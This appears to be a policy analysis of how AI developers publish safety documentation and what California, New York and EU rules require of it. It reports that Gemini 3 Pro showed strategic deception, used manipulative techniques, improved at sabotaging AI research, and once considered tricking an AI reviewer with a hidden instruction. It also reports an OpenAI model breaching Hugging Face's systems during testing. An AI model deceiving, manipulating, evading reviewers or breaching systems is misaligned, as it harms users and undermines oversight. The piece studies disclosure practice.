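The card's row on misalignment gives scores of 3 out of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 out of 4 on stealth. In the report, Google DeepMind adds that outside testers saw "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Its staff agreed that the behavior could affect users in rare cases when the model works as an agent. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. They may well be right, but a business planning to use the model as an agent would still want to know about the deception.

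Other testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though not reliably so in tasks with many steps. The card doesn't mention this either.

The card includes only the more reassuring of two results on manipulation. Google ran a study in which 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with arguments about the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also measured how often each model used manipulative techniques, partly in conversations where another chatbot played the user. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help the user make a decision. Google saw no sign that this made the model more persuasive and promised to keep monitoring it.

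The report also shows that Google ran its full set of weapons tests, and the misalignment tests behind the two scores in the card, on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. The outside testers used an earlier version too. Google compared the abilities of the two versions, found no material change, and ran a few more weapons tests on the final one. This is a reasonable shortcut, but the card presents the misalignment scores as results for Gemini 3 Pro without qualification.

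A model that realizes it is being tested might deliberately do badly to avoid being flagged as dangerous, which could affect many of the tests. In an appendix, Google reports that it looked for this and found no examples. It did find transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognized an artificial setting, and it printed extracts. In one, the model wondered whether the "reviewer" checking its work was an AI that it could trick with a hidden instruction. Extracts like this let readers judge the model's behavior for themselves, which they can't do from a score of 1 out of 4.

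### Which later Gemini models have a report

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the report on Gemini 3 Pro, although the company's index of model cards had entries for eight later Gemini 3 models by the end of June. Google tested some of these models for severe risks, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but put the results in their model cards. For others, it relied on tests of a different model.

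| Model | Date of card | Basis for the severe-risk conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Its own framework report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own tests, summarized in the card; the Gemini 3 Pro report for details |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 audio models | August 2026 | Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |
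| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Its own Safety & Security Report |

The severe-risk section in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* places the model in the Gemini 3 series and cites the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) explains the reasoning in the card for the audio models, which translate and transcribe speech. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash because they were the most generally capable models at the time, and neither reached any of the framework's levels.

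Carrying over a conclusion from a stronger model is safer than carrying over a low rating from a weaker one. If the strongest model in a series can't give an attacker significant help, a smaller one probably can't either. The argument is weaker when the smaller model can do something different. For example, Google's manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro compared a chatbot to flashcards, so its results may not apply to a model that talks to people aloud.

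Other cards in the series also refer readers to earlier cards, as those from GPT-5.2-Codex back to GPT-5 do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for its architecture and training data. The next card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers them to the 3.5 Flash card for known limitations. It also mentions that Google had recently strengthened its protections against severe risks. A framework report would be the natural place to explain the changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies on the 3.7 Flash card for details of data processing, hardware and software.

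Google returned to a full report with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. Cybersecurity takes up about seven. The report also has a section on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks, whereas the Gemini 3 Pro report described the safeguards without measuring them. The biggest change is in the space given to loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. The earlier report covered misalignment in a few pages as an exploratory topic, while the new one has a section on loss of control of about 30 pages or more. That section includes the finding that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

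Google also published a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), for people who want something shorter than 90 pages. It presents the company's approach and came out on October 13, the date on Argon's model card. The public therefore had three accounts of Argon's safety, each with a different level of detail.

Gemini 4 Carbon is a less certain case. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In early November, shortly before the release, the model cards index had no entry for Carbon. Google could assess Carbon separately or rely on Argon's report, as it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro for Flash-Lite.

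### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic reports each model's severe-risk tests in that model's system card. Its separate risk reports cover the company's models together at a given time. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards relate to each other, and judge the overall level of risk. The policy also requires an outside review in some circumstances.

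Reports published on a regular schedule can cover evidence that emerges between model launches. The incidents in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report affected the company's view of misalignment in general, so they would have been out of place in a card for one new model, and the cards for older models were already out. Anthropic could set out the argument once in August and cite it in September to support the higher risk rating in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

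The drawback is that the August report came before the September models. To apply the report's argument to them, Anthropic had to decide whether they differed from earlier models in any way that mattered. The card contained the evidence for that decision, some of it unfavorable. A reader who wants to question the rating therefore needs the report for the general argument and the card for the new evidence.

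Anthropic had earlier published a separate report on safeguards, alongside the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The report described the measures Anthropic applied to the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and its use in making weapons. These measures included classifiers that block dangerous answers and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Such measures can stay in place for several models, so it makes sense to describe them once. The ASL-3 report was a forerunner of the risk reports in this respect, but it covered one set of protections, while a risk report must judge the risk that remains.

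### Meta's single report

Meta's main safety document for Muse Spark is its severe-risk report, the Safety & Preparedness Report. This is a big change from 2025, when Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that Fortune compared in length and detail to Google's short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety experts criticized both cards.

Meta's report covers the risks before safeguards, then the risk that remains after them. This order fits the standard Samadi proposes for system cards, which is that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, the claim to the safeguards, and the safeguards to the remaining risk. If one of these links is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgment.

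By this standard, the Gemini 3 Pro card has a behavior and a claim for each severe risk, but little to connect them. The framework report supplies much of that connection but gives little detail about safeguards. It says Google DeepMind's protections against hacking "substantially reduce the risk posed", and explains that the model may analyze a public exploit or discuss defensive coding but should refuse concrete help with an attack. It doesn't report how often the model or its filters got this wrong, or how many jailbreaks succeeded.

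Because Meta publishes a single report, readers don't have to find a second document or work out whether it describes the same model. But when Meta releases a new version, it must either write another long report or rely on the old one. A programmer who only wants to know a model's license and limitations also has to look elsewhere or search a document written mainly for specialists.

### Whether separation is worth it

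The best reason to put the evidence in a separate report is that it leaves room for detail. Google needed about three pages to explain its hacking tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and covering five risk areas at that length would have crowded out the other material in a card meant for developers. Specialists can also find the argument in one place, and later cards can cite the report without repeating it.

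But evidence about one model can end up in a report on another, where readers may not look for it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it had not settled whether the model had reached the critical level for weapons. Google DeepMind later announced in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that Deep Think had not reached that level. The company's index still dates the Deep Think card August 1, 2025, and a reader who went to that card for the answer would have found the question still open.

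The same report also uses a new alert threshold for weapons. Google had revised its framework in September to focus more on the additional harm expected in the real world, and it considers the new threshold better calibrated. Deep Think had reached the earlier threshold, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one, even though it did significantly better on one set of biology tests. Gemini 3 Pro's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need, but part of the difference came from the new rules. Someone comparing the two cards could easily conclude that the newer model was simply less capable in this area.

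A report can also use evidence that is older than the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which measured whether AI helped novices with laboratory work more than the internet did. Such a trial is much closer to real life than a multiple-choice test, but it takes so long that the available results were for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was right to include these results because it would otherwise have had no evidence of this kind. However, they can't rule out that Gemini 3 Pro would have helped novices more.

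A company that doesn't have to finish a report by release day can wait for slow experiments and correct its mistakes, but it can also put the report off. In April 2025, in the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one coming soon. More than a year later, its safety page listed one such report, though some of the evidence had come out in other documents, such as the Deep Think card. Google also hoped to publish more about the version 2 hacking challenges, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card gave no hacking score. Anthropic's policy is stronger on this point because it sets a maximum interval between reports, so outsiders can tell when one is late.

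The easiest risk to reduce is that a card will look complete without its report. The Gemini 3 Pro card links to the framework report, but a reader who sees "CCL not reached" in all five rows has little reason to follow the link. Google could have added a sentence to the misalignment row giving the testers' finding about strategic deception.

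## How developers decide which document a release gets

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have fairly detailed rules about when the company must test a new version for severe risks, but much looser ones about what it must tell the public. They don't specify whether each kind of release gets a system card, a model card or an addendum. A developer can therefore follow its testing rules exactly and still publish very little.

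### When a new version needs new tests

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must test any new or updated release that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing internal report already covers the safeguards for that risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it
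- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights
- a small update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be much more capable than expected

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

This rule helps explain the GPT-5.1 addendum, in which OpenAI carried over GPT-5's biology rating but ran new hacking tests. GPT-5 was already rated High in biology and had the matching safeguards, so another High result would have changed nothing. It was below High in hacking, so a model better at hacking might have needed safeguards that OpenAI had not yet applied.

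Under this rule, OpenAI must estimate how capable a model is before it decides whether to measure it. OpenAI adds in a footnote that versions derived from a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. Such estimates can be wrong. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The decision about monitoring depended on the same kind of estimate as decisions about testing. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building.

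Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model outside the company. Under version 3.0 of its framework, it also reassessed an updated model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Since the rule changed in April 2026 with version 3.1, an updated model needs another full assessment only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A model that becomes much better at writing spreadsheets, for example, no longer needs one if Google DeepMind thinks it is still far from every threshold in the framework.

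Most improvements have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks, so the new condition could save a lot of unnecessary work. But it also means Google must judge a model's severe risks before deciding whether to assess them fully. To inform that judgment, Google DeepMind runs lighter checks after each round of later training. Staff look at the model's origin, size, types of input and general benchmark scores, and may run shorter versions of the early-warning tests.

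For these checks, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be its immediate predecessor. This prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. Anthropic's 2025 rule also prevented this, but it set numerical limits, while Google gives no figure for a "material" increase.

Google also defines "model" broadly. It treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so two products with different names could count as one model. Readers of a Gemini card can't tell from the model's name whether Google applied its rule for new models or its rule for later versions.

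A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, welcomed the clearer process in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but criticized how much it relies on internal judgment. Google writes that it may involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't explain when it would do so or what they would see. It also doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. These gaps matter more under a rule with two conditions, because someone inside Google has to decide whether a version meets both, and outsiders see only the result.

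Anthropic relies less on classifying each release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), periodic risk reports cover its models as they stand at publication, so a report can include a model whose launch seemed minor. Anthropic has also tied some reports to particular models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It made the promise because it had become harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked.

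### What the companies promise to publish

OpenAI promises to publish results under its framework for "major deployments". It will describe the scope of its tests, the results in each of its three risk areas and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. The promise doesn't specify a kind of document or define "major".

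OpenAI staff compile test results into an internal Capabilities Report and evidence about protections into an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses both to make recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation. A model that has gone through this process therefore has a fuller record inside OpenAI, even if its public document is thin.

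In May 2026, OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Under the new policy, OpenAI records its assessment of a covered model in a model report and publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. This wording lets OpenAI choose which public document to use.

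The newer policy is more specific about updates. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will revise the model report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. That might happen after further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if any of these conditions applies:

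- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice

The exception for an upcoming model is convenient for a company that releases new versions as often as OpenAI does, because staff don't have to revise a report that will soon be out of date. The next model should also bring newer information. But a planned release can be delayed, and people may keep using the old model long after the new one appears.

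Google DeepMind promises the public very little in the disclosure section of its framework. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities and may consider telling other organizations. Google DeepMind describes its practice of publishing separate safety reports on its website, but doesn't specify there which models will get one. This helps explain how the company could follow its framework and still not publish a report for most later Gemini 3 models.

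Anthropic commits to publishing its risk reports online, with some redactions, and aims to have outsiders review them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that independent review is mandatory only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. Anthropic could therefore publish many risk reports before it had to have one reviewed.

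### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get a separate card. The next day, OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework, which lists frontier models as its first example of releases that need testing. The framework names two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term.

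OpenAI's decision about GPT-4.1 makes some sense for severe risks. GPT-4.1 was not meant to be OpenAI's most capable model, and the company was about to release o3 with a full card. For the same reason, Google could later rely on tests of a stronger model for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's better performance made a safety report more important. The disagreement depends largely on which models GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was behind OpenAI's best reasoning models but clearly better at programming than GPT-4o, which many of its users were moving from.

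Comparison with a stronger model is also a poor guide to everyday behavior. A less capable model may be easier to jailbreak, invent more facts or handle a distressed user worse. GPT-6 Luna's lower scores for teenagers are an example. Developers have good reason to run fewer weapons tests on a model that is behind the frontier, but its lower capability reveals little about whether it will refuse harmful requests.

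OpenAI partly filled the gap when it added GPT-4.1 to its safety evaluations hub, a month after releasing the model to programmers. The hub didn't cover severe risks. A short note comparing GPT-4.1's relevant scores with those of a model tested for these risks would have let readers check whether GPT-4.1 was too weak to raise concern about them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release

Google used a different reason for delaying the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It didn't dispute that this was one of its most capable models, but it labeled the release experimental. Information about the model came out in stages:

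| Date in 2025 | Status of the model | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Released as experimental | None |
| Mid-April | Preview | A short model card |
| May 9 | Preview, with a new version | The card, revised to cover both versions |
| June 17 | Generally available | The technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family |

In early April, Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that experimental releases let the company gather feedback and improve a model before its full launch. Google planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, and Doshi said the company had already tested the model's safety. Google published the card before general availability, after about three weeks and critical press coverage.

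There is a good argument for waiting to write a long report. Google had a new version of the model by May, so a detailed account written in March would have described a version that many people no longer used. The argument is much weaker for a short card, which Google could revise as the model changed, as it did between April and May.

The main problem is that "experimental" described Google's plans for the model, not how many people could use it. Within a week of the launch, Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app, and people could try to misuse it whether or not Google considered it finished.

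Google's current testing rules are stricter than its publishing practice was in 2025. Google DeepMind requires the full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, even if that release is a preview. It allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal group accepts the risk. Releasing an experimental model for anyone to use for free would not fit that description.

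The framework still has no matching deadline for publication. Google could test a model before an experimental launch, satisfy the framework and publish the results months later. But Google published a model card and a framework report for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, although that model also began as a preview. This suggests that a developer can write about a model's safety before the model is final.

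### Pro versions that use more computation

OpenAI sells some of its models in a Pro version, which uses more computation to answer each question. Before GPT-5.5, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gap was easy to miss because anyone who looked for a GPT-5.4 card would find one. Readers had to work out whether the card's results also applied to the more powerful Pro version.

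OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains in its introduction how it covers GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", which means it works on a problem in several ways at once. OpenAI generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

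Whether one version's results apply to the other depends partly on what the test measures. Suppose a model solves 1 of 20 hard problems, or 5%. It may always solve the same problem and never the other 19, in which case running it ten times adds nothing. Or it may have a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, in which case ten independent attempts would include a correct answer to a given problem about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

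The model must also recognize which attempt succeeded. In hacking this is often easy, because the attack either opens the system or fails. A plan for a biology experiment is harder to check without a laboratory, so one would expect extra computation to help less there. The GPT-5.5 card suggests that it can still help:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, not counting refusals as correct | Below 80% | 81.67% | Experts' score of 80% |
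| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 30.97% |
| Professional hacking challenges | Too high for the test to be useful | Not tested | |

Pro passed the experts' score on the laboratory knowledge test, and GPT-5.5 did not. If the test had 60 questions, as it did in the later Astra card, Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the equivalent of the experts' score. OpenAI left Pro out of the chart and reported its score in a sentence underneath. On biochemistry, Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was about six times as large as GPT-5.5's, but both gains were far below the level at which OpenAI had planned to investigate further.

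Neither result changed OpenAI's decision, because it already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards. Using the base model's results is fairly safe in this situation, as long as the stronger version is still clearly below Critical. It is also reasonable when a test is too easy for the base model. OpenAI skipped the professional hacking challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale, so a better model couldn't have scored meaningfully higher.

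A third good reason is that the developer has already tested the base model with plenty of computation. To check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI tested it on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. The model could run many lines of investigation at once, and some campaigns lasted several days. It found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which flaws deserved more work. These results are better evidence about Pro's hacking ability than a quick test of GPT-5.5, and may be better than a quick test of Pro itself.

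The substitution is weakest when the base model is just below a threshold that would require the developer to act. It is also weak if scores are still rising with more computation. In the UK AISI tests of GPT-5.5, the model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at those limits. It completed one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in 1 of 10 attempts. It might have succeeded more often with more tokens.

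OpenAI's rules favor testing the stronger version. In the framework, OpenAI says that its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, "including by using the highest-capability tier of system settings". If Pro is the highest setting on sale, it is the natural one to test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also treats any single set of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people find better ways to use a model after its release.

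The choice matters most for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below High. If Pro reached High, OpenAI would have to apply security controls that a lower rating doesn't require. OpenAI's written discussion of these tests gives no separate result for Pro. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, and did much worse on problems that had held up a team for more than a day. Those low scores make it unlikely that Pro reached High, but a result for Pro on the hardest problems would have been more convincing.

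### Thin documents and thin testing

The cases so far, with three from earlier sections, show how a judgment about a release can affect what the public learns:

| Judgment | Example | Document that followed | Safety information gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a frontier model | GPT-4.1 | No card; an entry in the safety hub a month later | Some behavior scores, nothing on severe risks |
| Not a final release | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A short card after three weeks, a technical report after nearly three months | Delayed while the public used the model |
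| Same model with more computation | GPT-5.4 Pro | Only the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking | No stated reason to apply the results to Pro |
| Same model with more computation | GPT-5.5 Pro | A shared card | A stated reason and some separate results |
| A small change | GPT-5.1 | An addendum | New behavior scores, but no hacking scores |
| Weaker than a tested model | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Its own model card | A severe-risk conclusion based on another model |
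| A major new model | GPT-6 Astra | A full system card | Detailed tests, safeguards and reasoning |

A developer that considers a release minor may both run fewer tests and write less about it, so the table does not show that short documents cause the public to learn less. A longer document would have had little to add if little testing was done. For example, if Google relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro for the Flash-Lite card, it would have had no severe-risk results for Flash-Lite itself to add.

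Gemini 3 Pro is a better comparison, because Google had the same evidence when it wrote the card and the framework report but left the finding about strategic deception out of the card. The choice of document clearly affected what readers learned. The GPT-5.1 addendum is similar, because OpenAI ran hacking tests but didn't publish the scores. Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, according to Doshi, but the public had to wait for the results.

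An addendum can still be detailed, as OpenAI's was for GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI could have added a few hacking scores to the four-page GPT-5.1 addendum without turning it into a full system card.

The decision to write a full card may also lead to more testing, because an empty section on a serious risk would look bad. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 included several new biology tests, which fits this idea. But OpenAI may have both run those tests and written a full card because the model was more capable. To tell which came first, outsiders would need to know when the company chose the document and when it planned the tests.

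If a developer lists the tests it ran on each version, readers can at least tell whether a missing result means that the test wasn't run or that the result wasn't published. OpenAI already promises to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments. In the GPT-5.5 card, it explains in one sentence why it did not run the professional hacking challenges on Pro.

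## What laws and public commitments require of these documents

Until recently, publishing information about a new model was mostly voluntary for American developers. Many large companies promised to do so at the White House in July 2023 and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California has since made some of this reporting compulsory, the EU has its own rules, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

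### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the model, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if it would be irresponsible to publish them.

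The pledge sets no deadline, doesn't define "significant", and doesn't specify a type of document, so a four-page model card and a 200-page system card could both satisfy it. It covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Almost every large model released today is in scope if the frontier means the best models of July 2023, but if it moves as models improve, only a model that beats everything on the market is in scope. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a card, was probably in scope on the first reading but not the second. The case for including Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger, but Google could still publish its card late without missing any date in the pledge.

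Companies meant the pledge to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It's unclear whether that has happened, because California's law covers catastrophic risk but not bias or fairness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about all eight 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

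The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) initially had 16 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Their most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. For individual models, they only affirmed the existing practice of reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They also promised "public transparency" about how they assess and reduce risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

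In Seoul, companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders took part. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a developer can treat a slightly weaker model as out of scope.

### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved version exceeds the threshold, as does every later version built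 on it.

The computing total is less clear for a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, because the statute doesn't mention the computing power used for the larger model. Developers also rarely publish their totals, so outsiders often can't tell which models the law covers.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, count as large frontier developers and have to include more:

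| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also summarize |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way to contact it | Their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model |
| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| Supported languages and types of output | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Other steps taken under their safety framework |

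The left-hand column contains no safety tests, so a smaller developer could fit its whole report on one page. A large developer has to summarize its results, but the statute doesn't require scores, so a sentence like the ones in Google's short cards, which state that a model did not reach a critical level, might be enough.

SB 53 expressly allows developers to publish the required information in a system card or model card. The law covers a narrower set of dangers than most system cards do. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore comply without publishing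 anything about self-harm, invented facts or emotional reliance. OpenAI's October results on how GPT-6 Luna treats teenagers went beyond what this part of the law requires.

SB 53's timing rule is stricter than the White House pledge. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to third parties for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the label "experimental" would probably not have justified a three-week wait, because Google had opened the model to free users. More recently, Grok 4.5's card was dated six days after the model's launch. Whether this broke the law depends on how much computing power the company used and whether it had published the required information elsewhere by launch day.

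Models that only staff use don't need a transparency report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

### When a point release counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, where the rule is codified, requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore writes its own test, and the state can penalize it for not following that test. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so it may have no written test.

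Anthropic had proposed a transparency law that would require companies to publish a system card for a new model, or when they added "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. That wording might not cover an update that weakened a model's refusals without adding a new capability, while SB 53 might require a card for such an update, depending on the developer's framework.

No California agency can easily settle what "substantially modified" means. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts gave the attorney general power to make rules on the law's main definitions, but the final version dropped it. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend updates to the Legislature. Its review does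 not cover the meaning of "substantially modified".

SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't define that term either, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law.

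### Allegations and enforcement

The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers and are at most $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them. Grounds for a penalty include failing to publish a required document, breaking the company's own framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

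In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex, in the law's first public test (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently not applied them.

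OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. According to the card, OpenAI needed these safeguards only if a model rated High in cybersecurity could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

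If a developer can use a model's card to explain what its framework means, the card helps decide whether the company obeyed the law. OpenAI may have understood the framework this way all along, but its case would be stronger if it had changed the wording before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, about the Astra models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for "loss of control". The Astra card has long sections on alignment and monitoring, so the dispute may depend on whether those count as the promised assessment. A card's length doesn't show whether a company has published everything its framework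 requires. The attorney general does not appear to have sued over either allegation.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). All but one kind of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. No transparency report was due either, because the models were still in testing.

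In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach other organizations' systems and expose confidential information. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still thought California needed to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

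### The EU's two documents

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), they can use a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act. The EU's AI Office can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

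The code contains two main documents for individual models:

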